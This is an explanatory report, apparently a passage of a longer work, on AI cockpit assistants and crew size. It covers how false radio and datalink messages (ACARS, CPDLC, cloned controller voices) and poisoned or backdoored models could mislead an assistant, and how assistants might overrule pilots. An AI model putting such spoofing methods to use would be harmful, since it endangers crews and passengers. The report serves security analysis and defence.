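# Cyber and Physical Risks of an AI Assistant on Board an Aircraft

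## Smaller cockpit crews, AI assistants and aircraft security

An AI assistant on board an aircraft is software, usually with machine-learned parts, that interprets flight data and either advises the pilot or acts for the pilot. European research programmes and several companies are building them, some to make an ordinary two-pilot crew safer and some so that one pilot could eventually do the work of two. An attacker may be able to falsify the radio and sensor data an assistant uses, and the assistant can also make mistakes without an attack. In both cases somebody in the cockpit has to notice the error, so the security of these systems is hard to discuss without considering the size of the crew.

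### Two pilots and their automation

Airline pilots divide the work by role. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or, for most of the flight, through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, reads the checklists, and watches the instruments and the pilot flying. Pilots commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain stays in command in either role. Much of the safety of this arrangement comes from cross-checking, which means comparing a reading, decision or action with a second source or person. For example, when one pilot dials in a new altitude, the other looks at the display and confirms it aloud.

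Automation already does most of the steering. The autopilot holds height, heading and speed, and the flight management system (FMS) stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. Alerting systems warn of terrain, nearby traffic, engine fires and many other conditions. Most of this equipment cannot check whether the crew's instructions are correct. If a pilot enters the wrong waypoint, the FMS will guide the aircraft there, and the other pilot is the person most likely to catch the mistake.

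A copilot also does work that is not on any checklist. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, a Communications of the ACM article about a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, reports that a keynote speaker listed some of this work: pilots steady each other under stress, prevent boredom, agree on what a controller just said, and work with the cabin crew to handle a disruptive passenger.

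### Where one pilot may fly, and the proposals for more

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in all turbojets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They allow one pilot to fly certain turboprops commercially under some conditions. US airline rules also require at least two pilots, but many small business jets can legally fly with one.

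In September 2026, that American boundary moved towards larger crews. Since 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly versions of the Cessna Citation jet certified for two. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) explains why it stopped. An FAA review had found incomplete and even falsified training and checking records. Over 18 years, these Citations, when flown by one pilot, had also had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot Citations certified under the FAA's rules for smaller aeroplanes. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison cannot show how much a second pilot improves safety. It is consistent with a narrower suspicion that a cockpit certified for two pilots is poorly suited to one, though bad training could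 explain part of the gap. In October, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, agreed to keep discussing the matter with the industry, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026).

Manufacturers have proposed two steps towards smaller crews on airliners. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot is alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and both are in their seats for take-off, climb, descent and landing. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that pilots can take turns sleeping, and eMCO would let some of those flights operate with only two. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board.

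Pilots already spend short periods alone. Under the European guidance on "controlled rest", one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO segment would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the resting pilot would leave the flight deck.

### The European verdict and what has happened since

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid for a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The study, whose conclusion EASA published in June 2025, could not sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits as the reference. The main obstacles were detecting when the lone pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia (grogginess after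 waking, which can last up to 35 minutes), the loss of cross-checks, and toilet breaks.

Rutten and colleagues describe a simulator scenario in which the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers thought that an aircraft system might cross-check some predictable tasks, but they had found no technology or procedure that could make up for the missing colleague in every task.

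This finding reflects a lack of evidence, not poor test results for an advanced AI assistant. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems they intended to supply, so the study could not estimate how well those systems would work.

EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit", which would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and include some protection against security threats. Airlines would first use the new equipment with two pilots, and EASA could reconsider smaller crews only on evidence from those flights. Gilbert writes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency's January 2025 safety plan had already pointed in this direction. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an article for the US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), recalled talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and quoted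 ALPA's president as saying the push had stalled.

Regulators have done more on AI than on crew size. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed the following March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet replied to those comments and that a further proposal would cover individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of flight deck automation, among other subjects (Ryan, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, 2026). None of these steps allows an airliner to fly with one pilot at the controls.

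### Assistants in development

The most ambitious European project is DARWIN, led by Honeywell. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, it aims to make single-pilot flying at least as safe as flying with a full crew, with no more workload. The design has three layers: a rule-driven reasoning platform whose conclusions a pilot can trace, a layer that manages how pilot and machine work together, and a monitor of the pilot's state and workload. When the monitor detects trouble, the system can take over tasks.

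*Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (DLR, 2025) describes four flights of DARWIN with four test pilots in May 2025, in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia, Italy. The system escalated its alerts and took over tasks when the pilots acted out drowsiness, and started emergency autoland procedures when they acted out incapacitation. The pilots also simulated a passenger's medical problems, for which the system could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control. The trials show that the functions can run together in a real light aircraft. DLR gave no error rates or workload measurements, and the emergencies it listed were all medical or fatigue cases, none of which involved false data.

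Collins Aerospace leads a sister project, JARVIS, and pilots have tried its assistant in a simulator study. Commercial products are also arriving. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI for cockpits, including Merlin and Daedalean. Merlin Pilot now offers a virtual safety pilot and is meant to lead to autonomous flight. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to look for hazards. Another product, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew set out its options and spot what is uncertain. It is named after the decision method (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check) that the two pilots in the NLR simulator used to correct the diversion error.

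These products differ greatly in authority, meaning what an assistant may do without the pilot's approval. EASA classifies AI by its relationship to the human user. The table shows three levels, and a Level 0 below them covers software that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. The definitions follow an EASA conference paper (2026), and the examples for Levels 1 and 2 come from EASA's concept paper giving guidance on those levels.

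| EASA level | Division of work | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | AI supports the pilot's perception, analysis or decision; the pilot decides and acts | Visual guidance for landing |
| 2: human-AI teaming | AI makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically, under the pilot's oversight | Proxima, a virtual co-pilot |
| 3: advanced automation | AI runs an operation with little or no human intervention in real time | An AI system that lands the aircraft after its only pilot collapses |

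The Level 3 example is an illustration. When EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to that level in June, it referred generally to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. DARWIN's "level 4 automation" is on a different scale, so it does not mean a step beyond EASA's Level 3.

Less autonomous systems are likely to be approved first. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection.

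### Would an assistant make flying safer?

Supporters expect assistants to reduce workload, ease a forecast shortage of pilots and catch errors that tired people miss. The shortage is a reason to fly with smaller crews, but the savings from doing so are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected most airline cost categories to stay the same under eMCO, and saw no sign of the longer duty hours that might make it financially worthwhile. Catching errors is a better argument for assistants, and it applies equally with two pilots at the controls.

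The best-known estimate of the safety benefit of an AI assistant in the cockpit comes from *A safety impact quantification approach for early stage innovative aviation concepts*, an NLR report by Stroeve, Cahill and van Doorn (2017). They studied a "third pilot", an adaptive system that monitors the crew and the flight and shifts tasks between people and machine. It has three modes: silent monitoring, active support, and an override in which it takes charge of the aircraft. They estimated that it would cut the risk of a fatal accident by 43%, from 4.0 to 2.2 per ten million flights.

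The calculation started from a model of how accidents happen, built on 502 European accidents in 109 million flights and on expert judgement. The model breaks accidents into 425 basic events, such as a crew failing to recognise an unstable approach. The team kept the scenarios that carried 90% of the fatal risk and set aside events that the third pilot could not influence, which left 83. For each of these, experts chose a multiplier *c*, so that

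new probability = *c* × current probability.

A "considerable" decrease meant dividing an event's likelihood by 5, and a "major" one meant dividing it by 10. Failing to recognise an unstable approach was assigned a major decrease, because software can compare speed, height and position with fixed criteria and tell the crew to go around. With similar judgements for the other events in that scenario, its fatal risk fell by 93%.

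The estimate therefore depends entirely on the multipliers, and 12 of the 16 workshop participants belonged to the project developing the concept. They rated the idea rather than a working system. They mentioned possible harms but never judged that an event would become more likely overall. The underlying model also leaves out hijacking, terrorism and other security events, so the 43% doesn't account for an attacker who deceives the third pilot. Stroeve and colleagues called such results indicative, which seems fair. The estimate gives a reason to develop the technology for two-pilot crews, but it doesn't cover removing a pilot, because the calculation assumes both are present.

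Pilot unions object to the removal. ALPA and its international and European counterparts, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), have campaigned since 2023 under the name "Safety Starts with 2". The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined them in December 2026, as it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. They argue that two pilots check each other, share the workload when things go wrong and can replace each other. An ALPA attorney quoted by Francis responded to the claim that eMCO would relieve fatigue by saying that countries with tired pilots should adopt better rest rules. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the NLR researchers reached much the same view as the unions on cross-checking and incapacitation.

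In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the unions ECA and IFALPA accept AI systems that offer the pilot options, along with the reasons for them and the level of confidence, so long as the pilot chooses and can override any automation that follows. That condition would limit assistants roughly to EASA's Level 1. It also conflicts with the third-pilot estimate, in which Stroeve and colleagues expected a high impact where the machine takes control from pilots who have not responded to a warning. Achieving the whole 43% therefore requires an assistant with the authority to overrule the crew, and a compromise of that assistant would be far more serious than a compromise of one without that authority.

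### The vocabulary of security

Security engineers classify harm to information by which of three properties it damages: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (it is correct and nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). For a bank or a hospital, a leak may be the worst of these harms. In flight, a false altitude or a dead display can endanger the aircraft in a way that a stranger reading its route does not, and the crew cannot stop while someone investigates. Confidentiality still matters, because stolen design details can help an attacker prepare, and a system that watches pilots' eyes for drowsiness collects very personal data.

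Jamming is a radio attack on availability because it drowns out a signal, while spoofing is an attack on integrity because it imitates a signal so that the receiver accepts false data. Crews can often tell that data is missing from a warning or a blank field, and can turn to another source. Plausible false data may give no such sign. Rutten and colleagues listed it among the hardest failures to detect, using a false GPS position as their example, and wrote that detection depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. In their fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO segment.

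A system's threat surface is every point where an attacker could insert, change or block data. For an AI assistant, it can include radio links, sensors, databases, software updates and the data used to train the model. Regulators use the term intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) for a deliberate electronic attack that could affect an aircraft's safety, as distinct from a software bug or a lightning strike. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a component will fail by chance, but an attacker chooses when to act and may do so when the only pilot awake is busy.

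ECA and IFALPA list several attacks on AI, including inputs crafted to mislead a model, corrupted training data, back doors from suppliers and floods of queries that slow a system down. They add that an assistant working as designed can still cause harm if its output goes to another system or the pilot without a check that it makes sense.

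## What an onboard assistant reads, decides and controls

How easily a pilot can catch an assistant's error depends on where the data came from and what the assistant can do with its conclusions. In most published designs, software collects data, combines them into an estimate of the situation, works out a response and presents it to the pilot. A few designs can then carry out the response. The most detailed descriptions are of research prototypes, and commercial products may differ.

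### From data to advice

DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) is one of the best-documented onboard assistants. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes its three parts. A data collector gathers information from the aircraft's systems and from outside, such as weather and traffic. An AI module assesses the situation and generates options, and a crew interface displays them and handles the pilot's inputs. Ternus designed a version for routine flying that looks for changes along the route, including new NOTAMs, which are official notices warning pilots of things like closed runways.

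LeRAAT is a Stanford University prototype that uses a language model to advise pilots. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected it to a simulated Airbus A320neo. When a warning sounds or the pilot asks a question, the software gathers the aircraft's warning messages, flight data, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. It also searches the aircraft's manuals for the ten passages most relevant to the query. The language model uses all of this to write its advice. In one test, two hydraulic pumps failed on approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the model advised landing because more systems might fail if the flight continued. The three pilots who tried LeRAAT wanted it to include NOTAMs and to work by voice. Both changes would make it more useful, but NOTAMs would also be another route by which false information could reach the model.

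Other projects already process radio speech. Airbus's DragonFly demonstrator, an A350, transcribed recorded airport information and showed a controller's taxi instructions on an airport map, according to The Air Current. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University are developing speech recognition for conversations between pilots and controllers. AIR-DA, the cockpit assistant from the JARVIS project, tracks such conversations too, probably using speech recognition, since controllers usually give taxi clearances by voice. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots, who each flew three situations with the assistant and three without. It helped with clearances during taxi and take-off, decisions in cruise and preparing the arrival.

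Text can go into the aircraft's computers more directly. McGill's *ADvanced AIRspace Usability (ADAIR)* describes a project to make controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) a primary channel. Controllers use CPDLC to send clearances as text. One aim is to send more data from the ground straight to the avionics, the aircraft's electronic systems.

Some assistants also monitor the pilot. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) presents a virtual-reality cockpit that adapts its guidance to the pilot's mental state. The system estimates workload by shining near-infrared light into the head to track brain activity (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, 2025). To monitor the pilot, DARWIN also uses FMS data, which helps forecast the task load along the route, according to CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*. Because this monitoring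 can lead DARWIN to take over tasks, a false reading of the pilot could presumably shift authority to the machine.

Combining inputs, which engineers call data fusion, can remove errors. Causse and colleagues describe an eye-tracking assistant that warned pilots when they had gone too long without looking at an instrument. It gave false alarms because pilots do not always need to check, for example, the airspeed. Other researchers added flight data so that the alert depended on whether the lapse mattered, which substantially reduced unnecessary alerts.

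The reasoning step varies more. DARWIN combines explicit rules with machine learning, and a rerouting assistant called HARVIS learned from past flights and weather. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, used a method called TOPSIS to rank airports for a diversion. It compares each airport with an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one:

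score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from best).

The distances combine five equally weighted factors: spare runway after stopping, fuel on arrival, distance to the airport, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. Standard TOPSIS derives its best and worst options from the candidates' own values, so a false figure for one airport can change the scores of the others.

The table summarizes published accounts of four assistants. Where it shows no link to the controls, those accounts describe none, but a later version could have one.

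| Assistant | Documented inputs | Output to the pilot | Documented link to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-DA | Pilot-controller communication; other inputs not detailed | Help with clearances, cruise decisions and arrival | None |
| DARWIN | Pilot's state, task load, FMS data | Alerts, explanations, suggested diversions | Takes over tasks and starts emergency autoland |
| IPAS | Aircraft data, weather, traffic, NOTAMs | Timeline of events, airport ratings, recommendations | None; a "Plan Diversion" button opens a planning page |
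| LeRAAT | Flight data, warnings, weather, airport data, manuals | Written advice and answers | None |

### Four functions that designers can automate separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can perform four separate functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Sheridan had earlier placed automation on a single ten-point scale. Puca and Guglieri (2024) explain in *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, a review of research on single-pilot flying, that the later model rates the degree of automation separately for each function. A machine can therefore gather all the information and still leave every action to the pilot.

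In a diversion, gathering means collecting weather and notices for nearby airports. Analysing means working out, for example, whether an aircraft with a failed hydraulic system could stop on a wet runway. Choosing means picking an airport, and acting means changing the route or turning the aircraft.

The prototype that Paul and colleagues tested calculates stopping distances and ranks the airports, but the user has to enter the technical failure by hand, and the pilot makes and carries out the decision. The team intends to link the prototype to the aircraft's systems so that failure data arrive automatically. This would spare the pilot some typing, but it would also let a false sensor reading affect the ranking before anyone has looked at the reading.

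EASA's levels follow a similar division. Ternus explains that Level 1A covers support for gathering and analysing information, and Level 1B covers suggested decisions. The system begins to choose and act at Level 2.

This division matters for security because, if software performs all four functions, corrupting the first may be enough to affect the flight controls. False data from a radio or sensor can then reach the controls without anyone tampering with the assistant itself.

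### Three changes to the threat surface

**Data that a person once read now go directly into software.** Aircraft computers have long processed navigation signals and databases without a pilot reading them first, but NOTAMs and spoken clearances went to a pilot, who might notice that a notice had the wrong date or that a clearance made no sense for the flight. Software can make the same checks, but conventional software makes only those its designers included. Later versions of the assistant may also take data from other machines. In CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, JARVIS coordinator Stefano Riverso envisages the project's cockpit, air traffic control and airport assistants working together in future. False data accepted by one assistant could then reach the cockpit as the output of a trusted system.

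Remote computing could give attackers another way in. One of the challenges CORDIS lists for JARVIS is a move to an "edge-to-cloud" architecture, which splits data handling between local equipment and remote servers. It is unclear whether AIR-DA would depend on remote servers in flight. Puca and Guglieri argue that single-pilot airliners will need a fast, reliable and securely encrypted satellite link to the ground, and that no such link exists yet.

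**One component comes to summarise many sources.** Puca and Guglieri list centralised decision-making among the benefits that researchers expect from virtual assistants. DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot, a tablet app for choosing a diversion airport, gathers information that pilots would otherwise collect from several places, and 11 of the 14 pilots who tried it found that it sped up their decision (DLR, June 2025). *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes a single large model that would handle even more, including flight data, crew and controller speech, and written procedures. But collecting information by hand gives a pilot a chance to notice that two sources disagree. If the assistant resolves a disagreement wrongly without showing it, or misreads a value that affects every option, the error affects the whole display.

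A display can show its sources, but this information protects the pilot only if the pilot finds it and has time to read it. Pilots who tried HARVIS for rerouting sometimes found that it showed too much, which added to their workload. IPAS instead gives each airport an overall rating and a few coloured symbols, with the details on further pages. Ternus added the data source and a confidence level to the page behind each message. In a rehearsal with a pilot and a computer scientist, one of the two didn't realise that the messages opened when clicked, so Ternus added an instruction.

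*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models in a simulated cockpit, shows how designers can define a model's authority as a list of permissions. The model acts as the pilot monitoring. It can read the oil pressure and the warnings but not change them, and it can both read and change the fuel selector and other switches. It can neither read nor directly change some facts, such as whether the engine is running, which change only as a result of other actions. A model that cannot set the engine to "off" may still be able to stop it by cutting the fuel, so designers have to consider the consequences of each permission.

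Some published designs let the assistant control the aircraft's flight as well as its switches. Researchers worked on military assistants in the 1990s and 2000s, and one concept from 2003, COGPIT, could temporarily take control from a disoriented pilot. DragonFly had automated emergency diversion and landing. *DARWIN*, a project summary from SESAR JU, the EU partnership that co-funds the work, states that the pilot will always stay in charge. The system also starts an emergency landing when it detects that the pilot is incapacitated, so the two commitments are compatible only if that detection is correct.

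### A false report of a closed runway

Suppose a long-haul eMCO flight is an hour from landing, with one pilot asleep and the descent due to begin in 30 minutes. A false message reports that the only runway at the destination long enough for the aircraft has closed. The aircraft has 20 minutes of fuel beyond the plan and the required reserves. These illustrative figures allow a comparison of the time available to check the message as the assistant gains authority.

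If the assistant only displays the message, the aircraft stays on course. The pilot can check it with the controller or the airline's dispatcher (who follows the flight from the ground), look for a matching NOTAM, or check the airport's recorded information. The pilot has 30 minutes to do this before the descent, and the second pilot will return within that time. A pilot flying alone can make the same checks but has no colleague to help.

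Now let the assistant recommend a diversion to an airport off to one side, with the best point to turn ten minutes ahead. The same checks are available, but the pilot has a reason to decide within ten minutes, before the second pilot returns. The deadline is a soft one if there are other airports further along the route. The presentation could matter a great deal. A pilot who sees that the closure rests on a single unconfirmed message has a reason to call the controller, whereas a ranked list from which the destination has vanished gives no such prompt. (How far lone pilots follow bad advice is a question for a later section.)

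Loading the new route into the FMS for approval goes beyond what the published accounts of AIR-DA, IPAS and LeRAAT describe. The pilot could inspect the route on the map and would still have the ten minutes, although accepting it might take a single button press. Inspection would probably reveal nothing wrong, because the diversion airport is real, the fuel is sufficient and the path is clear of high ground. Only the reason for diverting is false. The controller is a better check, because the crew would normally need a clearance for the new route and the controller may know, or can find out, that the runway is open. This check would be weaker if the assistant requested the clearance itself and gave no reason.

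An assistant with the authority to fly the diversion could turn the aircraft at once, so most of the checking would come after the turn. The pilot might notice and take over, and the controller might see the aircraft leave its cleared route and call. A runtime monitor, a simpler system that checks a complex one and can block its output, might prevent the turn, but only if it had separate information about the runway. In the worst case the aircraft flies directly away from its destination, and every minute outbound needs another minute to undo. Ignoring wind and the turns themselves, the time available before a return would use up the spare fuel is

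20 minutes ÷ 2 = 10 minutes.

After that, the aircraft could still land at the diversion airport. The likely harm is therefore a disrupted flight and fewer options rather than a crash. The harm would be more serious if the weather there worsened, the aircraft developed a fault, or many aircraft received the same message and diverted to the same few airports.

As far as published accounts show, none of the four assistants in the table can divert an airliner because of a runway notice while its pilot is awake and well. But if the pilot has collapsed and an automated emergency system has to choose an airport, a false closure notice could rule out the best runway, with nobody on board able to question it.

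The same access to data could also expose the lie. An assistant might compare the message with current NOTAMs, the airport's recorded information and the positions of other aircraft. If three airliners have landed on the runway since it supposedly closed, the message is very doubtful. A lone pilot might not think to check the landing traffic, or might be too busy, but software could check it every time. The eye-tracking research gives some indirect support, since a second source of data reduced false alerts, though nobody in that work was trying to deceive the system.

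Comparing sources works only when they are independent. If the NOTAMs and the airport information reach the aircraft through the same compromised ground system, an attacker might make them agree. A true message can also conflict with other sources. For example, a report that a runway closed two minutes ago after a tyre burst will conflict with older notices. It would be safer for the assistant to show the conflict and suggest a call to the controller than to decide which source is right.

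It is unknown whether today's assistants would catch such a message. Published accounts of the AIR-DA, DARWIN, IPAS and LeRAAT trials mention no deliberately false data. FlightGlobal describes another trial in which 24 US Air Force student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI assistant from Stanford. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. Diagnosing such failures is a useful test of reasoning from incomplete evidence, but it doesn't test reasoning from evidence that an attacker has chosen.

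## False messages over data links and radio

A message like the false runway closure must reach the aircraft to mislead an assistant. Controllers and airlines send instructions by voice radio and through two text systems, ACARS and CPDLC. In ordinary airline use, none of these channels verifies who sent a message.

### How instructions reach the cockpit

On voice radio, a controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Other crews on the frequency usually hear the exchange and may notice something odd. Crews use very high frequency (VHF) radio over land and long-range high frequency radio or satellites over oceans.

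ACARS has carried short text messages since the late 1970s. Airlines use it for weather, flight plans, loading figures and maintenance reports, and many crews receive their departure clearance through it. The messages pass through the ground networks of commercial service providers.

CPDLC is more structured. Most of its messages, such as an instruction to climb to a given level, come from a fixed list, and the pilot answers with a standard reply such as WILCO ("will comply"). The aircraft takes instructions from one control centre at a time and rejects messages that carry another centre's address. Some CPDLC messages travel over the ACARS network, while much of Europe uses a separate network called ATN-B1. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) cites an estimate that CPDLC can cut the communication demands on a pilot by up to 84%.

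Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. It differs from encryption, which hides the content from outsiders. CPDLC's address check is not authentication, because an impostor can copy an address.

The text systems lack these protections partly because their developers built them before modern safeguards became common, as David Shepardson reported in Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026). Also, any airliner has to be able to talk to any controller in any country, which is easy on an open channel but much harder if both ends need the right cryptographic keys. Few outsiders could once have imitated the equipment, but software-defined radios have made that easier by doing in software what used to require specialised hardware.

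Some specialists have overlooked this weakness. *Potential Data Link Candidates for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), a survey of radio links for drones, described CPDLC as secure and therefore popular for confidential information. Security research from before and after the survey contradicts the claim that CPDLC is secure.

| Channel | What an attacker could do | What limits the attack |
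|---|---|---|
| Voice radio | Talk over a controller or invent an instruction | Radio range; the real controller and other crews may hear it |
| ACARS | Block or invent messages, or alter them inside a ground network | Radio range or network access; the message has to fit the flight |
| CPDLC | Cut the service, invent instructions or take over the connection | As for ACARS; the attacker also has to imitate the connection procedure, and the pilot's reply may alert the controller |

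For VHF, the curve of the Earth sets an upper limit on range. With a transmitter at ground level and the aircraft's height *h* in metres, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly

*d* = 4.12 × √*h*.

An attacker transmitting by radio from the ground has a line of sight to an airliner cruising at 11,000 metres from up to about 430 km away, and to one on approach at 600 metres from up to about 100 km. Hills, buildings and weak signals reduce the range. An attacker who has broken into a ground network might instead reach aircraft anywhere that network serves.

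### Attacks on text messages

Some operators have tried to keep their ACARS messages private. *Economy Class Crypto*, by researchers at Oxford and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, examines one of the ciphers in use. The cipher replaced each character with another according to a fixed scheme, and the researchers broke it with little effort. According to *Labs and Trust*, Strohmeier's slides for a conference talk, the team reported the problem in December 2016, and the recipient replied two months later, indicating that no further action would follow and arguing that neither standards nor regulations required anyone to change the keys. The main harm was to privacy, but the episode also shows that an operator can wrongly believe it has protected its messages.

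Forging a CPDLC instruction is harder than reading an ACARS message, because the attacker has to follow the system's connection procedure. In *You talkin' to me?*, Smailes, Moser and colleagues (2021) describe an attack in which an impostor gets between the aircraft and the real control centre, moves the aircraft's data link to a different frequency, and can then send it instructions without alerting the controller. They collected and analysed real data to assess how well the attack would probably work.

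If an attacker simply sends a false instruction in the controller's name, the pilot's WILCO may reach the real controller, who will ask what the pilot is agreeing to. *On the Implications of Spoofing and Jamming Aviation Datalink Applications* (2022) examined whether an attacker could hide that reply by jamming it, and the jammer succeeded almost 99% of the time in the evaluation. The study also searched air traffic data from 2021 for places where false altitude changes could bring aircraft on crossing paths to the same level. It identified 48 regions with a 90% chance of at least one such opportunity in a day. These opportunities would not necessarily lead to a collision, because pilots, controllers and collision-avoidance equipment would all still have a chance to prevent one.

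Over the ocean, controllers often have no radar and rely instead on ADS-C, a system in which the aircraft reports its position by data link. Lüscher, Strohmeier and Lenders (2024) describe *On the Security of Satellite-Based Air Traffic Control (ADS-C)* as the first investigation of the system's security. If an attacker can interfere with both the instructions to the aircraft and its position reports, the controller's display is no longer an independent check on what the aircraft is doing.

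In the most realistic test so far, *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026) built a working imitation of a CPDLC ground station and tried it on certifiable equipment from Universal Avionics, with help from air navigation providers. It could issue false flight instructions and deny the service to every aircraft in radio range. The researchers concluded that even a single rogue station could be a substantial threat, especially when pilots were busy or communications were already poor. The experiment showed that the equipment would accept false messages, but it provides much less evidence about whether a crew would obey them.

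CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, responded in the same month, issuing an advisory on CPDLC over ATN-B1 on 7 August. In the advisory's summary, reproduced in viry.cz's *CVE-2025-71409*, CISA acknowledges that attackers could inject messages and cut connections. It says the flaws do not in themselves make an aircraft unsafe, but can increase workload, delay important instructions and leave people less aware of the situation. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the missing authentication as high severity in its entry *CVE-2025-71409* (2026).

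These judgements are compatible. A false clearance does not move the controls of today's airliners by itself, and several people and systems could catch it. But CISA's reassurance is weaker for a pilot flying alone, because a second pilot helps to manage the extra workload and reduced awareness.

An attacker could also alter a genuine message on the ground, before it is sent by radio. ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, describes a hypothetical case in which an instruction to climb to flight level 260 (about 26,000 feet) becomes an instruction to descend to flight level 190. The message carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents that reveals accidental errors, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. The provider in this example has other defences that make an attack from outside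 difficult to prepare, but ICAO still rates its remaining vulnerability as medium-high.

### Imitated controllers

An attack on an unauthenticated data link has long been much harder to detect than a false radio call because, as *On Perception and Reality* explains, there is no voice to recognise. On the radio, a pilot may notice that the speaker is new to the frequency, uses odd phrases or does not sound like a controller.

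AI voice cloning reduces this advantage. The computer security expert Runa Sandvik (2026), in *About aircraft communications, geopositioning, and AI privacy*, mentions a 2025 talk at the DEF CON security conference in which Andrew Logan highlighted how AI could impersonate air traffic controllers and issue false clearances. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which deals mainly with electric air taxis, also describes attackers imitating a particular controller's voice in real time.

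Anyone with suitable equipment can already transmit on aviation frequencies, and hoaxers have occasionally done so in their own voices. Voice cloning makes the speaker more convincing, and the speaker could also keep up a conversation if the pilot asks a question. The attacker still has to know the call sign and give an instruction that makes sense at that moment. If the real controller hears the exchange, the attack may last only seconds, although a few seconds could matter close to the ground.

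The survey lists signs that might reveal an impostor, including irregular timing, unusual phrasing and signal characteristics that don't match an authorised transmitter. Software could look for all of these, but researchers have few recordings of voice radio in cities for training and testing such detectors, and certification guidance is limited. There is little evidence on how often an impostor would deceive pilots.

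### The US audit

In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a review of threats to aircraft communications. The review concludes that the text systems are vulnerable to interception and spoofing because of limits in their authentication, encryption and design. For example, a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance could delay a flight or create a safety problem.

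The audit covers spoofing, jamming and interference, which can be accidental. GAO examined eight systems that depend on radio signals and found that the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of them. The FAA had relied on a general assessment of all its systems. According to WMAL's *FAA Faces Electromagnetic Spectrum Security Gaps* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Times article, that assessment does not consider how particular threats affect individual systems.

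The FAA also cannot detect all such attacks as they happen. Its officials told GAO that they had no round-the-clock monitoring and lacked specialised tools to spot interference or spoofing, and gave budget constraints as a key reason. Suitable tools exist, as GAO points out in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), a post about the audit. For now, the FAA can investigate only after somebody reports an incident. An assistant that discarded a suspicious clearance without reporting it might therefore protect its own flight but leave the authorities unaware that someone was attacking other flights.

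GAO made nine recommendations on managing radio-related security risks, working with other organisations and securing the text systems. They include continuous monitoring and stronger authentication and data protection for ACARS and CPDLC, according to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026). In its post, GAO suggested that the FAA first comprehensively assess the threats and what is needed to address them.

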